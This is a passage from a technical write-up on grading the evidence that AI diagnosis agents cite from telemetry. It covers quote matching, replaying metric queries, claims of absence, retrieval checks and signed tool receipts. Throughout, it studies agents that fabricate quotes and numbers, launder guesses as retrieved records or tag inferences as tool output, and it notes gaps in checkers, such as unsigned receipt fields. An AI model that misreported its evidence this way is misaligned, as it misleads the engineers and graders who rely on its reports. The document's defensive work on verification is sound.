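C3 fails. Suppose the agent quoted `Out of memory: Killed process 4117 (java)` and gave payments as the component. No template in the environment contains that text, so the verdict is "not found". A harder version of the test adds a real memory kill of process 2290 in the cart service at 13:20. The wider search now finds the template, but the process number, component and time are all wrong, so the verdict is "altered". If the agent had quoted only `Out of memory: Killed process`, only the component and time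 would reveal the mismatch, so the grader has to compare those fields as strictly as the ones in the quote.

"Loosely" needs a narrow definition. If it means 85% of the fixed words must match, the rule accepts `Connection is available, request timed out after 30000ms`, which has seven of the eight words but the opposite meaning. Allowing two wrong characters per word would let `available` become `unavailable`. Models do drop words when they reproduce log lines. *LLMLog* (2025), which uses models to extract templates, gives the example of `rts: kernel terminated for reason 1004` coming back as `rts: kernel terminated`. Words missing from the end don't harm an existence check, but a word missing from the middle can. The safest definition ignores differences in case, punctuation and spacing, allows missing text at either end, and otherwise requires the quoted words to appear in an unbroken run.

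The rule also depends on the parser recognizing the fields, and parsers make mistakes. *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques* (2023) tested 15 parsers on 14 sets of logs averaging 3.6 million lines each. When every template counted equally, however rare, Drain's average score for grouping lines correctly was about 0.55, down from 0.75 on samples of 2,000 lines. Equal counting suits this purpose because error messages are often rare. *DeepParse* (Shetaia and Kauffman, 2026) explains that Drain assumes tokens with digits are variables, so it misses some complex identifiers and mistakes version numbers for variables. In their method, a language model writes patterns for the variable fields from a sample of 50 lines, and Drain then applies them. Across 16 sets of logs, this gave a fully correct template for 97.6% of lines.

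Mistaking a host name for fixed text is the more serious parser error, because the grader may then ignore a difference that matters, such as one of case. Mistaking a fixed word for a field only makes the comparison stricter than necessary. It therefore makes sense to require an exact match for any token that contains a digit and any name on the environment's list of components, regardless of the template.

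### Quotes that are hard to judge

A very short quote can match by chance. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) examined the three seconds before each of 80 failures on Android devices and found 305 to 11,209 log lines per window. Suppose each line has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a phrase such as "connection refused". If an agent made up that quote, it would still match a line in about 26% of windows with 305 lines and in almost every window with 11,209. Requiring a minimum length helps, but counting the templates that a quote matches is more direct. A quote that fits several templates doesn't identify a particular event, so the grader can treat it as unproven unless the citation also includes a valid record identifier.

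Long quotes can be ambiguous too, because programs often log the same message many times. The full Android collection had 44.3 million lines, of which 7.7 million were distinct. The payments timeout occurred 412 times, and a quote without a host or a time matches all of them. Any one match is enough for the existence check, but the grader should return all the matching identifiers, since the agent may have retrieved only some of those records. Preprocessing can hide the repetition from the agent. Riddell and colleagues, for example, kept only the first occurrence of each frequent message for each component. Verifying the count of 412 requires a different check.

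Redaction creates false rejections when the agent and the grader see different versions of a log. If the agent's tool replaces a customer's name with `[REDACTED]`, an accurate quote won't match the raw record, so the grader should apply the same redaction before comparing. Sampling is harder to handle because some systems store only a fraction of their log lines, and an agent that reads a live log may quote a line that the system later discards. The line's absence then doesn't prove that the agent invented it. A training environment can avoid this problem by storing every line. Otherwise the grader needs a copy of what the tools returned, or the option to answer "cannot tell".

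Agents also join several lines into one quote. Many error reports span several lines, such as a Java error followed by the list of functions that led to it, and a log collector may store each line as a separate record. The grader can split the quote at line breaks and match each piece, requiring the same component and the original order. If a quote has an ellipsis within a line, the grader should require both pieces to come from the same record. Otherwise `payments-2 ... Killed process 2290` would pass, even though the host comes from a timeout message and the rest from the cart's memory kill. The grader should also reject an ellipsis that removes a word like "not", because `Connection is ... available` reverses the meaning even when both pieces come from one record.

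An agent may also put quotation marks around a paraphrase. "The connection pool timed out after 30 seconds" is a fair account of C1, but no program wrote those words. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses code to fetch the cited source and check mechanical facts, such as whether a tool call is present or which of two events came first. A separate model call then judges whether the source supports the claim, and paraphrase is acceptable at that stage. A diagnosis report can make the same separation by keeping the quote field for exact text and putting the agent's own wording in the claim. A paraphrase in the quote field should still fail, since the agent could have copied the line, but researchers should count it separately from fabricated evidence so that it doesn't inflate the fabrication rate.

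### Measured error rates

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for quote matching in telemetry, and the available figures are for quotes from documents. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models and logs, lists grounding what operators read among the field's open challenges.

Kartáč and colleagues measured how many quotes a checker finds as it becomes more forgiving. These are four of their six models:

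| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Allowing ellipses | Also allowing formatting differences | Also allowing faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 79.6% | 91.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 45.6% | 62.1% | 85.5% |

Exact matching would reject 19.8% of GPT-5.4's quotes, although only 0.7% were invented. Most of the other rejected quotes differed only in formatting or had an ellipsis. A model sorted the quotes that string matching couldn't find, and its labels matched human labels on 89 of 100 examples, so the last two columns are approximate.

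Newer models copy text more faithfully. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotes and all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's matched the source exactly. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was only 44.8%, or 69.0% after allowing for formatting and ellipses. Strict matching may therefore cause few false rejections with a strong current model, at least when the source is a medical guideline.

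Two studies of academic references measured errors in approximate matching. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared the titles in 115 model-written references with real ones. At a similarity threshold of 80%, the checker accepted 24 invented references and rejected one real one. Raising the threshold to 90% cut false acceptances to 8 and increased false rejections to 3. At 95%, overall accuracy stayed the same, but the checker rejected 17.6% of the real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited a similar checker, using another model with web search as the judge. All 75 references the checker had confirmed were real, but so were 8 of the 75 it had classified as hallucinated.

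These thresholds probably won't work for logs. Log lines that differ by one word often record separate events, while paper titles that similar usually belong to the same paper. In the Android logs, replacing certain variable tokens with placeholders reduced the 7.7 million distinct lines to 0.7 million patterns, each covering about 11 different lines on average. An invented line therefore closely resembles many more real entries than an invented title does, so approximate matching should wrongly accept more invented lines.

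Researchers can measure a checker's false rejection and false acceptance rates in a training environment, because it has an unlimited supply of real log lines. They could make accurate quotes by truncating lines, wrapping them or removing their timestamps, and false quotes by changing a host, a code or a "not". Running the checker on both sets would give the two rates for that system's own logs.

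## Whether a metric value, a query result or an absence is as stated

C2 gives checkout's latency as 45 seconds. The grader has to check this by query replay, which means repeating the query's calculation and comparing the results. Searching the records for the number 45 is a poor check, because most numbers in a diagnosis report are not stored anywhere. A query calculates them from many stored readings when the agent asks for them.

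Prometheus, a widely used open-source metrics system, reads each program's metrics every few seconds and stores the readings as series, each with a metric name and labels such as the service. Many metrics are counters, which only go up until the program restarts. Volz (2021) explains in *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?* that a counter's absolute value is almost never useful, because it depends on when the program started. Engineers instead look at how much the counter rose over some period. In PromQL, the Prometheus query language, `increase(http_requests_total[5m])` gives the rise over five minutes, and that number exists only as the query's output.

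### One set of requests, several latencies

Suppose checkout handles 1,000 requests in five minutes. Of these, 980 take 0.2 seconds, 15 take 31 seconds and 5 take 38 seconds.

| Description | Latency | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 s | 851 seconds in total, divided by 1,000 |
| 99th percentile | 31 s | The 990th request in order of duration |
| Maximum | 38 s | The slowest request |
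| 99th percentile, estimated from a histogram | 45 s | See below |

All four figures accurately describe the same requests. "Checkout latency was 38 s" is true of the maximum but not of the 99th percentile, so a grader can't check the number unless the agent states which statistic it is. If the grader accepted any figure in the table, a guessing agent would have four chances to be right.

The last row comes from the way Prometheus usually stores latency. A histogram doesn't keep individual durations, only the number of requests in each range, or bucket. Suppose one bucket covers 30 to 60 seconds. It contains the 20 slow requests, and the other 980 are in lower buckets. To estimate the percentile, Prometheus assumes that requests are spread evenly within the bucket:

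30 + (990 − 980) / 20 × (60 − 30) = 45 seconds

An agent could therefore query real data correctly and report 45 seconds when the true figure is 31. Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries* gives a similar example, in which the 95th percentile is estimated at 443 milliseconds when the true value is close to 320. OpenTelemetry's *Histograms vs Summaries* gives an example in which an estimate of 360 milliseconds could be off by up to 60 milliseconds.

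In the payments incident, checkout uses a summary, which means it calculates its own 99th percentile and Prometheus stores the result. The stored value is 31 seconds, so C2 is wrong. If checkout had used the histogram above, C2 could have accurately reported a bad estimate. The grader should compare the agent's number with what the query returns, and leave the quality of the estimate to the support check.

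### Running the query again

A citation for a number needs the query, the time at which to evaluate it, the value and the unit. C2 could look like this:

```
source:  metrics
query:   max_over_time(checkout_latency_seconds{quantile="0.99"}[5m])
time:    14:07:00
value:   45
unit:    seconds
```

The query contains the window (`5m`) and the aggregation, here the highest 99th percentile recorded in that window. The check has five steps:

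1. The grader reads the query from the citation. A number without a query counts as unproven. Whether the agent itself ran the query is a matter for the retrieval check.
2. It confirms that the query parses.
3. It confirms that the metric and labels exist.
4. It runs the query on a frozen copy of the telemetry, at the stated time.
5. It compares the value and unit with the result, and the window and aggregation with the wording of the claim.

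For C2, the first four steps succeed and the query returns 31. The claimed 45 is 45% too high, so the verdict is "altered".

*From Natural Language to PromQL* (2026) describes a system that automatically repairs several mistakes models make in PromQL, including unbalanced parentheses and rate functions with no time range. A grader shouldn't make such repairs, because Prometheus would have rejected the broken query and the agent's number can't have come from it.

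A query with a misspelled metric name parses but returns nothing, so the third step has to be separate from the second. *PromCopilot* (2025), which turns questions into PromQL, also scores syntax and the choice of metrics separately. A grader can ask Prometheus for the series that match a set of labels. According to Prometheus' *HTTP API*, however, the list may include series with no samples in the requested period, so the grader should also check for samples in that period.

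The frozen copy is necessary because a live server keeps adding new readings and deleting old ones. Prometheus can write a snapshot of its whole database to disk, but one option leaves out recent data that it hasn't yet compacted into a permanent block. Blocks typically cover two hours, so a snapshot taken with that option soon after a 20-minute fault injection could miss the entire incident.

*Cloud-OpsBench* instead freezes its incidents by running the diagnostic tools in advance and storing their responses, an average of 599 per case for the smaller of its two test applications and 1,708 for the larger. When an agent makes a request, the benchmark puts the arguments into a standard form and returns the stored response. Every agent sees the same evidence, and a case takes up only a few mebibytes. But the benchmark can't answer a query that nobody ran in advance, and its metrics tool returns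 threshold alerts rather than readings, so a grader that has to check numbers like C2 needs the database itself.

Query replay is already in use for business reports. In the system described in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026), every number comes with a database query, and a separate component reruns the query. If the query fails or its result doesn't match the number within a tolerance, the system withholds the number.

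Replay shows that a query produces a number, but the query may still be the wrong one. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) measured how often wrong answers get past automatic checks on a data-analysis agent. The checks test whether the query uses real tables and columns, applies the required filters and period, and returns plausible values, but they don't replay a cited number. They rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a second set. The second sample is small, but both results suggest that a well-formed query with a plausible result is weak evidence that the answer is right.

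Telemetry queries can go wrong in the same way, and replaying them reproduces the same misleading numbers. A query that selects the test copy of checkout doesn't measure what customers experienced. PromQL will also calculate a rate for a metric that isn't a counter without reporting a problem, although Prometheus' *Querying basics* says the result will most likely be nonsensical. The same goes for averaging the percentiles of several servers.

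### How close the numbers must be

On a frozen copy, the same software running the same query for the same time should return the same number, apart from minute differences in floating-point arithmetic. The tolerance then only has to cover the agent's rounding. One reasonable rule is to accept a value if

|claimed − replayed| ≤ u / 2

where u is the size of one unit in the last digit the agent gives. If the query returns 31.2, then 31 passes because it is within 0.5. The rule is ambiguous for a number such as 400, which could be exact or rounded to the nearest hundred. The citation can avoid this by giving the value as the tool returned it, while the surrounding prose says "about 400".

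Some graders accept values within a fixed tolerance. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compares statistical results with the correct values at a tolerance of 0.01, both absolute and relative. An absolute tolerance works badly for telemetry, where values range from tiny fractions to billions. If the true error rate is 0.004, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts an invented rate of 0.012, three times as high. A relative tolerance of 1% rejects that rate but accepts 415 errors when there were 412.

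*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) evaluates model-written crisis reports against human-written ones. Its matcher requires the same unit and the same value to six decimal places, and it keeps percentages separate from other numbers. It also ignores dates and bare years from 1900 to 2100. That makes sense for crisis reports, but in a diagnosis report the same rule could skip a connection limit of 2048 because it looks like a year.

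The grader has to convert units before comparing values. A latency of 31 seconds is also 31,000 milliseconds, and an error rate of 0.02 is 2%. Memory units are a common source of confusion, since 256 mebibytes is about 268 megabytes. A count of 412 errors in five minutes is about 1.4 per second, so a report that gives 412 per second is wrong even though the number 412 matches.

### Why an honest number can change

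Re-running a query without a frozen copy of the data, or with different software, can return a different number even when the report quoted the original result accurately. One cause is the way Prometheus calculates increases. It has readings only at certain moments, which rarely coincide with the edges of the window, so it extends the trend between the first and last readings to cover the whole window. As Volz explains, the result can be a fraction such as 2.5883 even for a counter that rises only in whole numbers.

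Suppose payments counts its timeouts in a counter that stood at 150 before the incident, and Prometheus reads it every 15 seconds. The agent asks for the increase in the five minutes up to 14:07:00. The first reading in the window, at 14:02:05, is 150, and the last, at 14:06:50, is 562. The counter rose by 412, but the readings span only 285 of the 300 seconds, so Prometheus scales the result:

412 × 300 / 285 ≈ 433.7

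The log contains 412 timeouts and the metric query returns about 434. An agent can honestly report either number if it cites the query it used. Treating the two as equal would require a tolerance of over 5%, which would also let through many invented numbers.

Prometheus doesn't always scale the result to the full window. If the gap at either edge is more than 1.1 times the average interval between readings, Prometheus treats the series as having started or ended inside the window and extends the trend by only half an interval. It returns nothing for a series with fewer than two readings. If the payments service restarts, the counter drops to zero. Prometheus corrects for the drop but can't recover timeouts between the last reading and the restart, although they may still be in the log.

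Prometheus' *Feature flags* describes an experimental modifier, `anchored`, that turns off the scaling and returns whole numbers. It would give 412 here, but it is disabled by default. Other software runs PromQL with its own arithmetic. Elasticsearch, a search and storage system, estimates the counter's value at the edges from readings on either side, and Elastic's *Range vector functions* says its results can differ slightly from Prometheus'. The grader should therefore run the same software as the agent's tools, with the same settings, and allow only a small tolerance.

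If a request doesn't specify an evaluation time, Prometheus uses the current time, so a query re-run the next day covers a different period. The grader therefore needs the original time from the tool log or the citation. Even a small shift can change the result, because a window includes a reading exactly on its right edge but not one exactly on its left.

For a graph, Prometheus evaluates a query repeatedly at a fixed interval, the step. Suppose checkout's stored percentile is 31 seconds only from 14:05:20 to 14:06:20. A graph with a one-minute step includes the value at 14:06:00, but one with a five-minute step has values only for 14:05 and 14:10 and misses the peak. An agent could then report, without inventing anything, that latency stayed normal. At each step, Prometheus by default returns the latest reading from the preceding five minutes, so a value can also be several minutes old.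 VictoriaMetrics' *Prometheus Monitoring* notes that VictoriaMetrics, a compatible system, chooses this period automatically, which is another reason to use the same software.

Stored data can change as it ages, because many systems save space by replacing old readings with summaries, which is called downsampling. Elastic's *Downsampling concepts* describes how Elasticsearch can reduce readings taken every 10 seconds to one entry an hour and then delete the originals. For a metric that can go up or down, the entry contains the minimum, maximum, sum and number of readings. A query re-run on these entries can still find the hour's average and maximum but not its 99th percentile. For counters, this method keeps only the last value, although Elastic says that version 9.4 has an alternative that preserves resets. Thanos, which provides long-term storage for Prometheus data, creates five-minute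 summaries for blocks of data longer than 40 hours and hourly ones for blocks longer than 10 days.

Prometheus deletes readings after 15 days by default. Researchers may reuse a training incident for months, and a grader that queried the original server by then would find no data and reject every accurately quoted value.

### Counts

The 412 timeouts are log lines, so the grader can count them exactly, with no tolerance. In Loki's query language:

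`sum(count_over_time({app="payments"} |= "Connection is not available" [5m]))`

The phrase in the filter has the same text-matching problems as a quotation. If payments logs two different timeout messages, the count depends on which words the agent chose.

"412 errors" can also mean several things. If payments retries every request once and logs both failures, 412 lines represent 206 requests. If the errors continued after 14:07, 412 is correct for the five-minute window but too low for "since the configuration change". The claim should include the unit counted, the component and the period, so that the grader can compare all three with the query.

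An agent can report a wrong count without inventing anything if a tool limits its output. Suppose the agent's log tool returns at most 100 lines. An agent that counts those lines will report 100 errors, while re-running the query without the limit will return 412. "At least 100" would have been accurate. Prometheus can also limit the number of series in a response, so a report that "only three servers have errors" may just reflect a limit of three set in the request.

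### Claims of absence

Diagnosis reports often rule out a cause by saying that something didn't happen, for example that payments didn't restart between 14:00 and 14:10. There is no record to cite for an absence, so the natural evidence is a query that returns nothing. But a query can also return nothing because of a misspelled service name, the wrong hour or a break in data collection.

According to Prometheus' *Query functions*, `absent_over_time` detects missing data by returning 1 if a series has no readings in the window. It also returns 1 for a metric that has never existed, so an agent that misspells a metric's name gets a result that seems to confirm the data is missing. The grader must check that the named component and metric exist before accepting the absence.

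It then has to establish that Prometheus was collecting the telemetry. Each time Prometheus tries to read a program's metrics, it records a metric called `up`, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. With a reading every 15 seconds, a ten-minute window should contain 40 values of `up` for each payments server, all of them 1. Fewer than 40 values means there was a gap, and a zero means an attempt failed.

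Gaps in telemetry are most likely during failures, when the data is most needed. A program that has crashed or run out of memory can't report its metrics, and when a series stops arriving, Prometheus marks it as stale and returns no value for it. An empty result can therefore mean either that a service produced no errors or that it was too broken to report them.

The grader can look for the restart only after these steps. The function `resets` counts how often a counter dropped, which normally indicates a restart. But if Kubernetes replaced the payments container with one under a new name, the new container starts a new series and no counter drops. The metric `process_start_time_seconds`, which many programs publish, covers both cases, since any payments process that started between 14:00 and 14:10 contradicts the claim. This check would still miss a process that started and exited between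 two readings, so the grader should search the event records too.

There are four possible outcomes:

| What the grader finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Complete telemetry and no restart | Confirmed |
| A restart at 14:05 | False |
| No restart, but no readings from 14:04 to 14:07 | Cannot tell |
| No restart, but the agent's query covered only 14:06 to 14:10 | True, but the citation doesn't establish it |

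In the third case, a narrower claim could still pass, for example that the available telemetry shows no restart and has a three-minute gap.

A training environment can cause false claims of absence. When a request isn't covered by its stored responses, *Cloud-OpsBench* returns either an error or an empty result, depending on the tool. An agent that receives an empty result can't tell whether nothing happened or the benchmark didn't store the answer. Penalizing the agent for concluding that nothing happened would be unfair, but rewarding that conclusion would teach it to treat missing data as proof. Returning "not available" for every uncovered request would avoid the problem.

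### A vendor's ledger

Logz.io, which sells log management software, describes a check of this kind for its own diagnosis agent in *Part II* (2026). The software around the agent records every tool result in an evidence ledger that the model can't alter, and gives each result a short identifier derived from its content. The agent must attach an identifier to every finding. Ordinary code then checks whether the identifier is in the ledger, whether the tool call returned any data, and whether the agent has reused one identifier for claims that the tool result can't support.

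Logz.io found that checking identifiers wasn't enough, because an analysis could cite real data points and invent smooth intermediate values between them. So the code extracts every count, rate and percentage from the report and compares each one with the cited result. It labels each number as grounded, misattributed, fabricated or uncited. The description doesn't mention durations, so it's unclear whether the check would cover the 45 seconds in C2.

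Comparing a report's numbers with saved results checks them against exactly what the agent received, whereas replaying a query can return different values because of extrapolation, downsampling or deleted data. But the comparison can't reveal that a query was wrong, and Logz.io acknowledges that a report can accurately reflect data from the wrong period. The ledger distinguishes results that contain data from empty ones, which helps catch findings that have no data behind them. Claims of absence need separate treatment, though, because a legitimate "no restarts" usually rests on an empty result.

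Logz.io gives no figures for how many numbers fall into each category or how often the code mislabels one. It says it measures each check in a detection-only mode before letting that check change a report, so some of the checks may not yet block anything.

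## Whether the agent retrieved what it cites

C5 would pass an existence check because the configuration change is real, but no tool ever returned it to the agent. The agent saw a message showing that the first timeout occurred at 14:02:41, after the request had waited 30 seconds. The wait therefore began at about 14:02:10, and a reduced connection limit is a common cause of this error. From this, the agent wrote that the configuration had changed at 14:02:10, as though it had read the record.

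*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this citation laundering and reports that a training reward sometimes misses it. The retrieval check catches it by comparing the report with a log of what the agent received.

### Set membership

Let E be the set of identifiers of all records that tools returned to the agent before it submitted its report, and let C be the set of identifiers that the report cites. The report passes if

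C ⊆ E

which means that every cited identifier is among those returned. Suppose the agent's log search returned 100 of the timeout errors, t1 to t100, and its search for deployments returned the cart deployment, d1. The configuration change, k1, is in a change log that the agent never opened. Then:

E = {t1, …, t100, d1}

C = {t1, d1, k1}

The report fails because k1 is not in E. The out-of-memory kill in C3 has no identifier to compare because no such record exists. Liu, Cui and colleagues likewise count a nonexistent identifier only as fake, not as unretrieved, so researchers can measure invention and guessing separately.

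A quote that matches several records passes if at least one of them is in E. A number passes only if the log shows that the agent ran the cited query for the stated time and received the stated value. An agent that writes a sensible query without running it fails, even if replaying the query gives the number in the report.

E should also include any records in the agent's instructions, such as the alert that started the investigation.

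A membership check can be too strict when several records contain the same fact. If payments had logged "pool resized to 5" and the agent had read that line, it would have known about the change without retrieving k1. *Cloud-OpsBench*'s annotators handled a similar problem by searching all the stored tool responses for every output that reveals a required fact. A container's labels, for example, appear in some listings, in the container's description and in the description of the deployment that created it. A grader with a table of such equivalents can distinguish an agent that read the fact but cited the wrong record from one that guessed.

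Some systems require cited documents to have been retrieved, instead of scoring whether they were. *Wayfinder* (2026), which learns from an agent's citations where to send searches, saves a document to memory only if the agent cited it and a tool returned it. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a passage should cite, and the model can only answer with a paper it has already retrieved. Deleting C5 from the payments report would remove the false citation but also hide the guess, so a training environment should record the failure first.

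There seems to be no published rate of citation laundering in diagnosis reports. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that from under 1% to 5% of cited web addresses, depending on the platform, came from the model's memory rather than its search results. The rate for telemetry could be quite different, because a model can memorize a popular web address during training but can only infer what a new system's change log contains. If the inference matches no record, the cited evidence is fabricated.

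### What the log must contain

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, lists what a useful tool-call record contains: the tool, the format of its inputs, the values the agent supplied, the result, and the later steps that used the result. For the retrieval check, the saved result has to be the text the model received. Several common features of agents make this difficult.

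Tools often shorten their output. If a search finds 412 errors and shows the agent 100, a grader using a log made before the cut will count the other 312 as retrieved, though the agent never saw them. A recorder that shortens long outputs to save space causes the opposite error: the grader rejects accurate quotes from the missing part. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that logs every action it takes, also limits what it records, but it marks each step that exceeds a limit, so a grader can answer "cannot tell" for a citation that depends on such a step.

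A tool call can also succeed without returning the evidence the agent needed. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends distinguishing usable evidence from a completed search with no match, missing instruments, restricted access and failed collection. Only usable evidence adds records to E. A completed search with no match can still support a claim of absence, so the log should include that result too.

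Subagents complicate the question of who retrieved a record. A main agent may ask a second model, the subagent, to search the logs and return a short summary. There are two simple ways to define E in this case, and both fail:

- If E contains everything any subagent received, the main agent can guess a record that a subagent saw but left out of its summary, and the guess passes.
- If the grader treats the summary as an ordinary tool result, a line that the subagent invented can count as retrieved.

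A better rule counts a record as retrieved only if a tool returned it to the subagent and the subagent passed it on in its summary. The grader then needs the subagent's tool calls as well as its summary.

Code raises a similar problem, because a program can read data without printing it. Suppose the agent writes a script that reads every latency measurement for checkout and prints only the maximum, 31. The agent can cite 31 as the script's output, but it hasn't seen the individual measurements and shouldn't quote one. The log should keep both the script and its printed output, but only the output should count as retrieved.

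The grader may still want to know which files the script read, for example to catch a maximum taken from the wrong server. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes an agent whose subagent uses a shell command to start another program, which reads several files. A log of tool calls may show only the first command. The paper's system also observes processes and files through the operating system and keeps those observations separate from what the agent's software reported.

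This extra recording slows programs down. In Wong and Chen's three test workloads, the version designed to run on any operating system increased the median running time by 62% to 409%. That version also checks activity at intervals, so it can miss brief events. A training environment could avoid most of the slowdown by letting scripts read telemetry only through a library that logs each request.

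Outside a training environment, the necessary log may not be available. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tried to measure how many of their cited web pages research agents had opened. This was impossible for Gemini Deep Research, which returned a report and links but no record of its tool use. In another system's logs, many page openings appeared only inside the results of other calls, so counting only the opening actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

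Anthropic's search tool returned page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't see what its models had read. They could see only that Sonnet 5 had fetched the full page for 1.1% to 3.5% of the links it cited, and Opus 5.5 for 0.2% to 2.3%. The models may or may not have read enough of the other pages in the search results.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* shows that a grader can be much less accurate without the log. The researchers inserted failures into the work of a personal-assistant agent and tested several graders. When one of them, Gandalf, could inspect the agent's final files and data but not its tool calls, it detected 52% of the failures and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean runs. With the full log, it detected 74% and wrongly flagged 7%.

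### Is a correct guess harmless?

One objection to failing C5 is that the guess was right. An engineer who reads it will restore the connection limit, and payments will recover. Anyone who doubts the citation can find the record in the change log. Experienced engineers act on hunches too, and penalizing a good one could slow the agent without improving its diagnosis.

But the citation implies both that the change happened and that the agent saw it. The engineer relies on the second claim when deciding what still needs checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a paper on overseeing agents during long tasks, uses a judge that rejects evidence that presents claimed verification as actual verification, or an attempted action as a successful one.

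A correct guess may also lack the details needed for a repair. In an illustrative case from *Cloud-OpsBench*, a currency service can't find its own containers because it looks for two labels and the containers have only one. One agent reads which labels the service requires but never retrieves the containers' labels, so it names the right fault without seeing which label is missing.

This kind of shortcut is common. The researchers audited 100 runs that had reached the correct diagnosis without the full evidence. In 73% of them, the agent stopped at a revealing log line or event and never checked the setting or resource behind it. In another 22%, it guessed from evidence that also fit other causes. These figures don't measure how often citation laundering happens, because the agents may not have cited records they hadn't retrieved, but they do show that a correct diagnosis is weak evidence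 that the agent looked at the faulty setting.

Guesses can also match real records by chance. Suppose the payments service receives a routine configuration update every ten minutes. A guess that an update happened in the minute before the errors would then match a real record about one time in ten, whatever caused the failure. When it matched, the existence check would accept the guess, and the engineer might undo a harmless update.

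Training can make an agent more likely to cite evidence it hasn't retrieved. If the training set contains only a few kinds of fault, the agent can learn which configuration changes usually go with which errors and cite those changes without looking for them. These guesses would be right less often on a live system with other faults, but the reports would look just as well supported.

These are good reasons to reject the citation, but not to stop the agent from guessing. The report could say that a configuration change is the likely cause and that the agent has not looked for one, so the engineer would know what to check first. Similarly, if the model merely asserts that one file came from another, *K-Dense BYOK* records the link as "declared" and never upgrades it. A label like that would make it clear that C5 is a hypothesis.

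### Tool receipts

The retrieval check fails if the agent can edit the log. An agent with access to the machine that stores it could add a search that never happened. A tool receipt is a signed record of a tool call and its output, made by the software that runs the agent and not by the model. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that creates one for every call. A receipt for the search that counted the payments timeouts could look like this:

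```
id:            r-17
tool_name:     log_search
input_hash:    (fingerprint of the query)
output_hash:   (fingerprint of everything the tool returned)
result_count:  412
facts:         {component: "payments", first_error: "14:02:41"}
timestamp_ms:  (when the call ran)
duration_ms:   150
signature:     (see below)
```

The fingerprints come from SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one character of the text gives a different code. The signature uses a related method, HMAC, which also needs a secret key:

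signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key)

The model never sees the key, so it can't make a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula includes neither the count nor the facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count of 412 to 500, and the signature would still be valid. Signing the count and facts too would fix this, or the grader could recompute them from the saved output, whose fingerprint is signed.

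NabaOS gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, and tells it to tag each claim in its answer with a type of source and a receipt. The types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the ways people acquire knowledge. Ordinary code then compares the claims with the receipts. These are the main types:

| The model's tag | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Direct tool output | The receipt exists, its signature is valid, and its count and facts match the claim |
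| Inference | The facts behind the inference are in the receipts |
| Absence | The cited call returned no results |
| Outside source | A tool fetched that source |
| No evidence | Nothing, and the claim is flagged as unverifiable |

C5 has no receipt of its own. If the agent makes up an identifier, the lookup fails. If it cites r-17 instead, the code finds no configuration change among that receipt's facts.

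But the facts field holds only the few values the software extracts for each tool, so even a log line that the agent quoted correctly might be missing from it. For diagnosis reports, it would be better to save the whole output and search it for the quote. The rule for absences is also too generous, because it accepts any empty result, even one caused by a misspelled query.

### The NabaOS test

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained one of six types of inserted error, with 200 scenarios for each type.

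| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that nothing was found when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. A classifier that used only features of the response detected 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives NabaOS's overall detection rate as 91%, but the six types of error are equally common and its detection rates for them average 87%.

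The errors were inserted by a fixed procedure, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" or adding a call identifier that didn't exist. Real agents may make mistakes that are harder to detect. For example, an agent that guesses a configuration change could attach the identifier of a real but unrelated search. Basu acknowledges that real errors may differ in kind and subtlety, and calls the benchmark a first step.

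Self-tagging also depends on the model including tags and applying them accurately. About 92% of Claude's responses included the tags, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. NabaOS treats an untagged response as having no evidence, which is a safe default. The greater risk is that a model tags its inferences as direct tool output, which training would encourage if it earned a higher reward. The checks for nonexistent calls and wrong counts would still work, because they don't depend on accurate tags.

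Signatures may be unnecessary in a training environment. An ordinary log does the same job if the grader keeps it on a separate machine that the agent can't write to. Signatures are useful when receipts pass through software or storage that the grader doesn't control.

### Tying each claim to its own log

A citation and a log can each be valid but come from different attempts. Suppose an agent attempts the payments diagnosis eight times during training, and one attempt retrieves the configuration change while another guesses it. If the training software accidentally pairs the report from the attempt that guessed with the log from the attempt that retrieved the change, C5 passes.

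Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by computing one fingerprint over everything that should belong together. In simplified form:

D = SHA-256(event log ‖ claim ‖ position in the answer ‖ cited text ‖ run and source version)

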